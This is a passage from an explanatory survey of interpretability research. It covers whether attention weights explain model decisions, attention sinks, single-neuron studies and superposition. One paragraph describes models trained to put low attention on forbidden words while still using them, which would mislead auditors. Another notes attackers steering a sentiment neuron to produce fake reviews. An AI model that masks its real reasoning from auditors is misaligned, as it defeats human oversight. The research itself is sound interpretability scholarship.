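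"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, as they should if they explain a model's answer. It used the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word, and the change in the output when the word is left out. It compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. It rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when the LSTM was replaced with a simple layer that processes each word alone. The paper suggests that the LSTM may have lowered the agreement because it mixes words together before attention weighs them.

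Jain and Wallace also reasoned that different weights should lead to different answers. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times while keeping everything else fixed, and often the output hardly changed. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative review, the network had put much of its weight on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. A heatmap of the second set would highlight "was", a much less plausible reason for the same answer. Notes about diabetics were an exception, where a few words determine the answer and moving weight away from them did change the output.

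Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, which asked only whether the weights rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how the network had processed the words before that. They set a vector's weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the network still chose the same class out of five or ten. Removing the vector with the most weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84–90% of cases neither removal changed the decision, even though these networks typically averaged over ten or fewer sentences. This is surely in part because the texts repeat their evidence. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

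Next they removed vectors one at a time until the decision changed, starting with either the largest weights or the largest gradients. In every network that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In networks with no mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Networks that mixed only neighbouring words also changed their decisions after far fewer removals than recurrent ones. These results agree with Jain and Wallace's suspicion that attention weights are a decent guide to importance when each vector still stands for one word, but not once the vectors also contain information from surrounding words.

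### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the experiments with altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, so no network existed that would produce the replacements. They also had a lot of freedom in choosing them. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, and it isn't surprising that many combinations of 179 weights lead to the same single output number.

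Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all, by making all the attention weights equal. On two sets of news articles, this made almost no difference. F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, went from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both sets, because altering weights that don't matter proves nothing. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the network from eight random starting points. For notes about patients without diabetes, the weights varied greatly between runs, so the large differences that Jain and Wallace had found there were less remarkable than they looked.

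Their most ambitious experiment was to train a whole second network that gives the same answers as the first with different weights. It minimises

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where λ sets how much the second term counts. This worked. On all four remaining datasets the second network was about as accurate as the first, while its weights differed from the originals by 0.41 to 0.51 on a scale (Jensen–Shannon divergence) that ends at 0.69.

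To find out whether these new weights were as good as the old ones, they passed both to a very simple network that sees each word in isolation and has to average the words with the weights it receives. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
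| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Second, adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original weights than with any it could learn itself. The adversarial weights were worse than equal weights on both kinds of review and did well only on the anaemia data, where they had stayed closer to the originals. Ordinary training therefore produces weights that contain information about which words matter for the task.

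This reply concedes a good deal, though people often cite it as a refutation. Two trained networks can give nearly the same answers with very different attention weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that this should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention. They argued that attention offers *an* explanation, and that several can be valid at once. Jain's answer appears in slides for a talk that he and Wiegreffe later gave together, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). He agreed that an answer can have several valid causes but asked whether attention identifies the one the model used, and the 2019 experiments don't show that it does.

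A weaker standard asks only that an explanation be plausible and useful to people. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that testing this would require experiments with people. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied whether attention maps increased users' trust in a model and reliance on it, using only tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance. They concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation. Bastings and Filippova mention a more favourable result by Strout and colleagues, in which people finished a task faster with the help of attention trained for that purpose.

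### What carries over to transformers

Bastings and Filippova point out that most of this debate was about LSTM classifiers with one attention layer. Text classification was also a poor choice of task, because random attention weights hardly affect the results, whereas a translation network gets much worse if its weights are all equal. A transformer needs attention because it is the only way for information to get from one position to another.

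The other difficulties are worse in transformers. Jain and Wallace's models produced one attention pattern per text. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters has 40 layers of 40 heads, and so about 160,000 patterns for a text of 100 tokens. Researchers studying BERT often simplified the analysis by using only the last layer's attention from a special summary token and combining the heads. But eleven earlier layers have already mixed information from different words by that point, whereas in the LSTM classifiers only the encoder had done so.

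Researchers can also deliberately train a model to have misleading attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues trained models, including BERT, to put little attention weight on forbidden words while still using those words to make predictions. An auditor who checked only the attention weights would conclude that the models ignored the forbidden words.

Averaged attention weights can reveal little about what a language model uses, even when nobody has tampered with them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions that tell a model not to produce a certain word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word anyway, the share of attention on the word's mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 both times. These are averages over all heads and layers, so a few heads may well have behaved differently,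 but nobody could have predicted from the averages whether the model would obey.

Bastings and Filippova recommend gradients and similar saliency methods to developers who want to know which input words mattered. These methods follow the whole calculation from input to output, and a gradient takes one line of code. Ding and colleagues got better word alignments from saliency than from attention even in translation, where plots of attention began. But saliency methods that delete a word to measure its effect can produce a text unlike anything in training, and scores for single words can't describe how the words acted together.

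### What a weight leaves out

The weight α_ij that position i gives position j affects the output only by scaling position j's value vector, as in the worked example with "cat" and "chases". A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. Kobayashi and colleagues accounted for this in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They found that in BERT, the separator between texts receives a lot of weight but contributes little because its value vectors are so short. Length alone doesn't determine a vector's effect either, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel when the head adds them.

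Different weights can therefore give exactly the same result. In the same example, both occurrences of "the" have the value (0, 0), so moving weight from one to the other changes nothing. In general, n weights that sum to 1 and must reproduce a vector with d entries can still vary in at least n − 1 − d independent ways. For a head with 64-entry values and a text of 128 tokens, that is at least 63. Brunner and colleagues (2020) worked this out for transformers. As Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is Attention Explanation?*, Brunner's group separated the weights into a part that affects the output, called effective attention, and a part that doesn't. Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative weights, but a transformer head is certain to have some if the text is long enough.

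#### Where a head looks and what it copies

The split between weights and values goes deeper than arithmetic on a single sentence. If x_i and x_j are the vectors at two positions, written as rows, a head's four matrices enter the calculation in two pairs:

score of j for i = x_i (W_Q W_Kᵀ) x_jᵀ / √d_k

contribution of j to i = α_ij x_j (W_V W_O)

W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the queries, keys and values, and W_O converts the weighted sum of the values back to the residual stream's size. Elhage and colleagues call W_Q and W_K the query-key circuit, which determines which positions the head attends to. They call W_V and W_O the output-value circuit, which determines what the head writes to the stream from those positions.

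Training can set the query-key and output-value circuits independently. Two heads could have the same query-key circuit, and so identical attention maps, while one raises the score of the word it attends to and the other lowers it. In an induction head, the query-key circuit finds the match and the output-value circuit copies. A line from "it" to "animal" in an attention diagram shows only the effect of the query-key circuit. The head might be copying the noun's meaning, its grammatical number or just its early position in the sentence.

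#### Attention as kernel smoothing

The comparison with kernel smoothing that Shalizi draws leads to a similar conclusion. Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed the method in 1964. To estimate a value at a point x₀, it weights each known value y_i by how similar its point x_i is to x₀:

estimate = Σ_i y_i K(x_i, x₀) / Σ_j K(x_j, x₀)

In a kernel smoother, the kernel K is a function that measures similarity. If K is e raised to the scaled dot product of a query and a key, the smoother is an attention head, and a layer with many heads smooths with many kernels at once. Shalizi credits Tsai and colleagues (2019) with the first published statement of this connection. "Similarity" is a loose word here because the query and key matrices differ, so "it" can match "animal" strongly even when "animal" hardly matches "it".

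The statistical view also explains why the entries of a query or a key mean little by themselves. Only the dot product of the query and the key affects the output. Rotating all queries and keys in the worked example by 90 degrees changes the query from (2, 1) to (−1, 2) and the key of "cat" from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), but their dot product is still 3. So one can identify the product W_Q W_Kᵀ from the data, but not the two matrices in it. Shalizi adds that even the product is identifiable only if the token vectors are fixed, since one can otherwise transform them and change the product to compensate.

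One of BertViz's displays shows the separate entries of queries and keys. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose attention faded with distance, and found that a small number of the 64 entries produced the effect. This is true of the model Vig studied, but applying the same rotation to the queries and keys could spread the effect over all 64 entries without changing the model's behavior, so the entries are a poor place to look for separate mechanisms.

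### Weight that goes to the first token

Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token. If attention were even, a token that occurs twice in a text of 128 tokens would get about 1/64. They concluded that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply to the current word. For example, the head that links direct objects to verbs mostly attended to the separator when the current word wasn't a noun. From layer 5 on, the gradients also showed that small changes in attention to the separator barely changed BERT's output. Clark and colleagues doubted that the separator stored a summary of the text for use by other heads, because over 90% of its own attention went to the separators themselves rather than across the text.

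Vig found the same pattern in GPT-2, where many heads put all their attention on the first token. Since the weights must sum to 1, a head with no match still must put its weight somewhere. Xiao and colleagues (2023) named these tokens "attention sinks" and found that models fail badly if a program drops the first tokens from memory to save space, because the weight then lands on tokens that do carry information. A model may therefore need a sink even when the sink contributes almost nothing to the average.

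Barbero and colleagues, in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), add a reason why training would favour attention sinks. Attention mixes information between positions, and after many layers the vectors at those positions risk becoming too alike. A head that attends to the sink mixes in very little, which keeps the vectors distinct.

Vig had suggested giving models a dedicated empty position for this purpose. OpenAI did something close to it in its gpt-oss models of 2025, which add a learned constant b for each head to the bottom of the softmax:

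weight of j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_k))

Here s_j is the score of token j. Suppose a head attends to four tokens that all score 0. Ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.25. With b = 4, each gets about 0.02, and the head adds almost nothing to the stream. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), by researchers on Alibaba's Qwen models, uses another solution. It multiplies each head's output by a learned gate that can go nearly to zero, and the sinks largely disappear.

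These changes affect how one should read an attention map. In GPT-2, a thick line to the first token usually means that the head found nothing relevant. In gpt-oss, having only faint lines can mean the same thing. In a model with gates, a map may show a thick, plausible line even though the head's gate is shut and no information passes along that line.

### Vectors that no longer stand for one word

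An attention map labels each position with its original word in every layer, even though the vectors in later layers also hold information from other positions.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LLMs Explain't* when they tried to learn how language models represent abstraction, for example that a Labradoodle is a dog, by following the attention between such words. They compared each token's vector at successive layers with its original vector, and by the middle layers the two no longer pointed in nearly the same direction. They then damaged the calculation in several ways: they shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the scores before the softmax, and swapped positions. The resulting plots still seemed to show linguistic structure.

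If that holds up, an attention map that looks linguistic is not evidence that the model processes language that way. But Abdelhalim and colleagues report each finding in only a sentence or two, with no figure for how far the vectors had turned, no count of sentences and no measure of how "linguistic" the plots looked. The only model they name in connection with attention is BERT, in an illustration. They give full tables for their other experiment, on word vectors.

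The first finding is also weaker than it sounds. A vector changes direction whenever the model adds something to it, but the original information may still be there. Brunner and colleagues tested this more directly and found that BERT's tokens largely keep their identity through the layers, though less so in deeper ones, while also taking in a lot of information from other positions. The token labels on an attention map are therefore more often incomplete than wrong, since they leave out what came from those other positions.

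Some heads should produce tidy plots even on shuffled inputs. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put over half their attention on the previous token, and five that did so on the next one. Neighbouring words are often related, so such a head seems to track grammar in almost any sentence. The way to test whether it does is to score its attention maps against annotated sentences. When Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the attention of all heads together with word vectors, it found the right governing word for 77% of words. The same probe scored 30% on a copy of BERT with its word vectors intact and random weights elsewhere. BERT's attention does contain real structure, but people who look at plots may still see more of it than there is.

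As a partial remedy, Abnar and Zuidema proposed following the weights through all the layers to estimate how much of each input word reaches a given position. Bibal and colleagues report that one version, attention flow, matches Shapley values (a standard way of dividing credit among inputs), while raw attention weights do not.

### What interventions on heads support

The 2019 experiments changed only the attention weights and left the rest of each head unchanged. Researchers who study transformers more often ablate or patch a whole head, which tests the weights and values together without assuming which word a vector stands for.

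Grimsley and colleagues argued on philosophical grounds that attention can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can intervene on it while holding everything else constant. Changing a head does affect everything downstream of it. But an experimenter can hold everything upstream constant and measure the downstream response, as in experiments in most other sciences.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports that Michel and colleagues set the output of each of BERT's 144 heads to zero in turn and found that most contributed very little. Many of the patterns that BertViz can display therefore need no explanation. Voita and colleagues removed heads from translation models to see which ones the models needed. According to Clark and colleagues, these tended to be heads with a recognisable function, such as following a grammatical relation,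 attending to a neighbouring position or picking out rare words. This supports the lookup picture, because the heads whose maps make sense to people were more likely to matter.

Removing heads one at a time can also understate their importance. If two heads do the same job, the model still works when either one is removed and fails only when both are. Setting a head's output to zero causes another problem, because later layers may never have received a zero there during training. Many researchers now substitute the head's average output instead.

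Some interventions are precise enough to be useful. Kadem and Zheng report that researchers have adjusted selected heads to reduce toxic output and to change what a model writes about. Jain and Wiegreffe no longer think attention helps much to explain single answers, but they consider it important for understanding how transformers work in general, and list copying as one behaviour it supports.

The best evidence for the lookup picture also comes from copying. In the GPT-2 circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", three heads copy the remaining name. Wang and colleagues, who discovered the circuit in 2022, checked both what these heads attend to and what they write, and found that the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's score. When they disabled the copying heads, other heads that had contributed little took over part of the copying, which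 confirms the warning about heads that share a job. For these heads, on sentences of this kind, a thick line from the last word to "Mary" does show that the model is copying "Mary".

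## Whether single neurons stand for concepts

The heads that copy "Mary" do roughly what their attention maps suggest. A neuron has no such map, so researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what those inputs share. They developed this method mainly on image classifiers and later applied it to language models. If a neuron stands for cats, it should activate on cats, it should activate on little else, and the network should use it to process inputs about cats. Few of the famous studies tested all three conditions.

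### Cats and sentiment

The best-known neuron came from a network trained at Google. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues asked whether a "grandmother neuron", one specific to a single kind of thing, could arise without labels. They trained a network with a billion connections on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. Its only task was to reconstruct its input, with a penalty that favoured sparse activity.

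Le and colleagues tested each neuron as a detector by trying 20 thresholds and keeping the one that best separated cat faces from other images. The best neuron was right about 75% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no cat" and 67–68% for the best of 100,000 simple filters. So at least one neuron carried some information about cats, but they didn't test whether the rest of the network depended on that neuron.

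Dean and Ng (2012) announced the result in a Google blog post, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*. They wrote that the network had "discovered" what a cat looks like, but gave no accuracy figure for the neuron. Six years later, DeepMind (2018) used "cat neurons" as a general name for interpretable neurons.

The evidence for the sentiment neuron was better. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted a simple sentiment classifier to the network's activations and found that it relied mostly on one unit. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone distinguished positive from negative reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.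 When they fixed the unit at 1, the network generated mostly positive reviews. When they fixed it at −1, the network generated negative ones, though some still contained positive sentences.

*Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes how an attacker could set the unit to +1 or −1 to produce fake reviews with a chosen sentiment.

Radford and colleagues took the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% to suggest that almost all the network's information about sentiment was in that single number, but this doesn't follow, because the other units could contain the same information. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest found that removing the sentiment neuron barely affected a classifier's accuracy and sometimes improved it, and that a classifier given 100 random neurons did better than one given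 the sentiment neuron. They also found that the network's final state depended heavily on the end of a text, a weakness Radford and colleagues had suspected. The steering result still holds, since changing the sentiment neuron does change what the network writes, but that neuron was only one of many places where the network stored information about sentiment.

### Single neurons and random directions

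If neurons are the natural units of a network, they should be easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this before most of the landmark studies appeared. Let φ(x) be the list of a layer's activations for an image x. To study neuron i, researchers look for images that maximise

φ(x) · eᵢ

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so that the product is just the neuron's activation. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v, which mixes all the neurons in the layer. On handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a neuron. They concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons.

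The max step in an MLP gives a reason to expect single neurons to stand for concepts. Rotating a head's queries and keys together changes nothing, but the max step acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' values before it can change the result. In the worked example, the max step turns the two neurons' values from (1, −2) into (1, 0). If the values are first rotated by 90 degrees, they become (2, 1), which the max step leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −2) instead of (1, 0). The neurons' own axes therefore have a special role in the network's arithmetic, though training need not put a concept on each of them.

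Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a score. They used images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to about 1,200 concepts, such as lamps, wheels, stripes and colours. For each unit (in these networks, a detector that runs at every position of the image), they highlighted the 0.5% of positions where it was most active. Then they compared the highlighted area with the area people had marked:

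score = area in both / area in either

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its best score was above 0.04. This threshold is low. When the two areas are equally large, only about 8% of each has to overlap. But the threshold can't be very high, because a unit that highlights 0.5% of the positions can score at most 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them.

Next, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer. The rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it afterwards gives the same answers. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the neurons in this layer matched human concepts much better than random directions did.

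The disagreement probably arises because people readily see a theme in a handful of top images, even when the images don't match any one concept on the list. I would trust the score more than people's impressions here, although the list contains only concepts that people thought to label. The automatic labels were also imperfect. Human raters accepted 71% of them in the network's last convolutional layer, counting only units that people could interpret, and accepted 91% of labels written by other people.

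Random directions are also a weak comparison. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with directions that an algorithm had chosen to summarise a layer's activity. The study's 481 participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a direction, then chose which of two new images belonged with them. They did better with the chosen directions in both networks tested, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This measures how coherent the images look to people. Neurons might still be good units for other purposes, such as tracing circuits, where a 2026 result partly restored the case for using them.

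### What breaks when a neuron is deleted

A neuron can match a concept without mattering to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, deleted units one at a time and compared the damage with how selective each unit had been. They measured selectivity as

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class of image and m₂ its average on all the others. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to all scores 0.

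Selective units were no more important than the rest. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in one for small photographs, where the negative relationship came mostly from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, deleting selective units also did no more harm than deleting others. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units "may be misleading".

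DeepMind told the public that interpretable neurons are no more important than confusing ones, which goes beyond what the experiment by Morcos and colleagues showed. In a network that classifies scenes, a unit that detects snow is easy to interpret, but it scores low on class selectivity because it responds to ski resorts, glaciers and mountains. The researchers noted that they hadn't measured selectivity for features like this.

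Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They confirmed that deleting one unit hardly affects overall accuracy, then looked at each class separately. Deleting a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15% on bedrooms and 23% on youth hostels. With 365 classes, losing 15 points on one of them lowers the average by only 0.04 points, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of what a specialised unit does. A unit's selectivity did predict how much deleting it would hurt the worst-affected class.

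Some class always loses the most accuracy, even after a harmless change, so the size of the largest drop means little without a comparison. The result is still convincing, first because the damaged classes matched the images that activated the unit. Deleting a waterfall unit cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50% and also hurt accuracy on fountains and hot springs. Second, deleting random sets of units barely changed accuracy on a class, while deleting the ten most important units reduced it by more than 40%.

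Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, give the defenders' best case. In another scene classifier, the four units most important for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues tested how well the network could tell ski resorts from everything else, where guessing gets 50%:

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer (512 in all) | Accuracy on ski resorts |
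|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy across all scenes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern held for the other classes too. In a network that generates images, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels from pictures of churches. The other objects stayed intact, and the buildings behind the trees became visible. Switching on 20 door units added doors, but only in sensible places, such as where a window had been, and not in the sky.

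So these networks do use their interpretable units. But the table shows that they use a small group of units for "ski resort", and no single unit stands for it.

As with attention heads, deleting units one at a time can understate their importance. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also points out that deleting units from a finished network can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. The networks managed without selectivity, and some did better, so Leavitt and Morcos suggested that studying selective neurons may be a "red herring". I don't think it is for someone trying to understand an existing network, because a network that could have worked without a bed detector may still rely on the one it has.

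### Zoom In and the neuron for cats and cars

By 2020 there was evidence both for and against the old idea that single neurons stand for concepts. A group at OpenAI decided to study one network, an image classifier called InceptionV1 with around 10,000 neurons, closely enough to find out. They planned to go through it neuron by neuron in a series of articles in the online journal Distill, taking the old idea "really seriously".

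The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Olah and colleagues labelled all three claims speculative. They compared them with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which was "horribly wrong", and argued that a strong claim can be worth stating even if it turns out to be false. They also allowed that a feature might be a mixture of neurons, though they found single neurons the most helpful unit in many cases.

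Their best evidence concerned neurons that detect curves, and it included more than the images that activated those neurons most. When they generated images from scratch to maximise a neuron's activation, the images contained curves. Photographs that activated the neuron moderately contained less perfect curves. The neuron responded to artificial curves at the expected angle, but not strongly to straight lines or corners. As they rotated a photograph of a curve, the neuron's activation fell and the neuron for the next angle became active. The weights leading into the neuron combined shorter pieces into a curve, and later neurons used the result to detect circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They still couldn't rule out a rare second kind of image that activates these neurons.

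The essay examines no other neuron as thoroughly. Its general claim that most neurons (or sometimes other directions) are understandable rests on "thousands of hours" of looking at them, and it gives no count of successes and failures. The essay describes its evidence that features recur across networks as anecdotal.

The same essay contains the best-known counterexample to the neuron picture, a neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this one don't appear to detect a property that cats and cars share, such as sleekness. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, explains that a neuron for sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets, and reports that researchers who ran such experiments found that these neurons don't. The images that Olah and colleagues generated for the neuron show whiskers, furry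 legs and shiny bonnets, and nothing intermediate between a cat and a car.

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen and colleagues tried to generate the ideal image for one neuron and kept getting a cross between a yellow dog and a bathtub. It was one of the polysemantic neurons that ended what Sharkey calls the first wave of interpretability research. They wrote that their results showed how little anyone knew about neurons in that part of the network.

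Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for anyone who wants to interpret a network's weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and a researcher can't consider them one at a time. *Zoom In* already offered superposition as the likely cause.

The essay still greatly influenced the study of neurons. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit the essay and related work on Distill with laying the foundation of modern mechanistic interpretability. Distill went on to publish articles on curve detectors and other families of neurons, and researchers then applied the approach to language models.

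### Why top-activating examples mislead

A researcher who only looks at a neuron's strongest activations can easily miss most of what it does. Consider a hypothetical neuron in a language model. Suppose that 1% of all tokens have to do with football, and that the neuron fires on 90% of those tokens and on 5% of the others. In a text of 100,000 tokens we would see this:

| | Tokens | Tokens on which the neuron fires |
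|---|---|---|
| About football | 1,000 | 900 |
| About anything else | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,850 |

The neuron is 18 times as likely to fire on a football token as on any other, but only 900 of its 5,850 firings, about 15%, are on football tokens. If it fires hardest on football, its top 20 examples, and even its top 500, may all be about football. A researcher who reads only those examples will call it a football neuron and miss the 85% of its firings that are on other tokens.

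How much this matters depends on how strong the other firings are, because an MLP multiplies a neuron's output vector by its activation. Suppose the hypothetical neuron averages 10 on football and 0.5 elsewhere. Football accounts for 9,000 of a total activation of 11,475, or 78%, so "football neuron" is a reasonable name. If the neuron averages 10 on football and 8 elsewhere, the name is badly wrong, even though the top examples look the same in both cases.

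Top examples can't reveal cases where the concept is present but the neuron is inactive, either. Bau and colleagues found a unit in their image generator that was usually active when the network generated large windows, but they also show pictures with windows for which the unit was inactive.

The concept a neuron seems to stand for can also depend on the dataset used to study it. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, using several datasets, such as Wikipedia, books and questions from a website. A neuron's top sentences often had an obvious theme within one dataset, but could have an equally obvious, unrelated theme in another. Each dataset contains only a narrow range of the sentences people might write, so its top examples show only part of the neuron's behaviour. The same thing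 happened with directions that mix many neurons, so studying directions instead of single neurons doesn't remove the problem.

People had known about some of these risks for a long time. Le and colleagues warned in the cat neuron paper that the most activating images "may suffer from fitting to noise", and used a second method as a check. Testing a neuron on new data also helps. One unit in the scene classifier of Bau and colleagues seemed to detect airplanes, so they tested it on ImageNet, which has different images and classes. A simple threshold on the unit told airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where chance would be 50%. That is good evidence that the unit detects airplanes, though far from perfectly.

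### Descriptions written by GPT-4

Studying neurons by hand is slow, and language models have far more of them than InceptionV1. In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to automate the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their subject was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total. For each neuron they took three steps:

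1. GPT-4 received pieces of text that strongly activated the neuron, with the activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then received only the description and new pieces of text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The researchers compared the predictions with the real activations. The score was close to 1 if the two rose and fell together and about 0 if they were unrelated.

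The third step improves on just naming a neuron, because a bad description gets a low score. Most descriptions scored poorly. Only a little over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged this and noted, among other limitations, that a neuron may have no short description and that describing when a neuron fires leaves out what it does to the rest of the network.

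A high score could overstate a description's accuracy, because the text used for scoring included many of the neuron's strongest activations. In the football example, a description that says only "football" would score very well on such a sample. Later in 2023, Huang, Geiger, Potts and colleagues ran stricter tests in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They first took each description literally and checked whether the neuron fired on all the text the description covered and on nothing else. Then they changed the neuron's activation to see whether this affected how the model handled the described concept. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

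These tests are demanding because hardly any neuron fires on all and only the instances of a concept, and other neurons may compensate when one changes. But people who say "this neuron represents X" normally mean a claim about that strong, and the evidence doesn't support it for most neurons in GPT-2 XL. The method has lasted better than its first results, and researchers now routinely use one model to describe the parts of another, although those parts are often sparse directions instead of neurons.

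### Neurons with well-tested roles

Some neurons in language models have passed harder tests. Miller and Neo describe one in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023). They gave GPT-2 Large a text about picking fruit from an apple tree, where the next word should be "an", and a matching text about a lemon tree, where it should be "a". They patched activations from the first text into the second, one neuron at a time, and found a neuron in a late layer with by far the largest effect on "an". Its output vector also closely matches the model's vector for that token, which explains this effect. Because they found the neuron through its effect on the output, they didn't have to guess its role from a list of examples.

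Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched more widely in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They trained probes to detect more than 100 properties of text using only a few neurons, in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. When a probe needs just one neuron to detect a property, that neuron is a good candidate for a concept detector. They found a neuron that responds to French text, and ablating it harmed the model's predictions on French much more than on other languages.

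Such dedicated neurons appeared mostly in the middle layers, for broad properties such as the language of a text. In the early layers, the probes usually needed several neurons to recognise even a common phrase, and each of those neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases.

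## Whether superposition and sparse features give the right units

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found shared neurons in early layers, as one would expect if a model stores each phrase as a direction across many neurons and stores more phrases than it has neurons. Most of the field's tools since 2022 rest on that idea, but in 2026 some researchers went back to using neurons as their units.

### Three features in two dimensions

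The idea assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) splits into two claims: a network's activations break down into features that can be understood separately, and each feature corresponds to a direction. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. The Michael Jordan neuron example relied on this hypothesis.

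The best-known evidence that models store features as directions comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". We should also expect directions because a neuron starts by computing a dot product, so it can read a feature stored as a direction in one step, whereas a feature stored another way could take several layers to read. The calculation that first detects the feature can still be arbitrarily complicated.

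Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so it might seem that they can hold only two features. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a network small enough to understand completely. It squeezes a list of n features, x, into m numbers, h, and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

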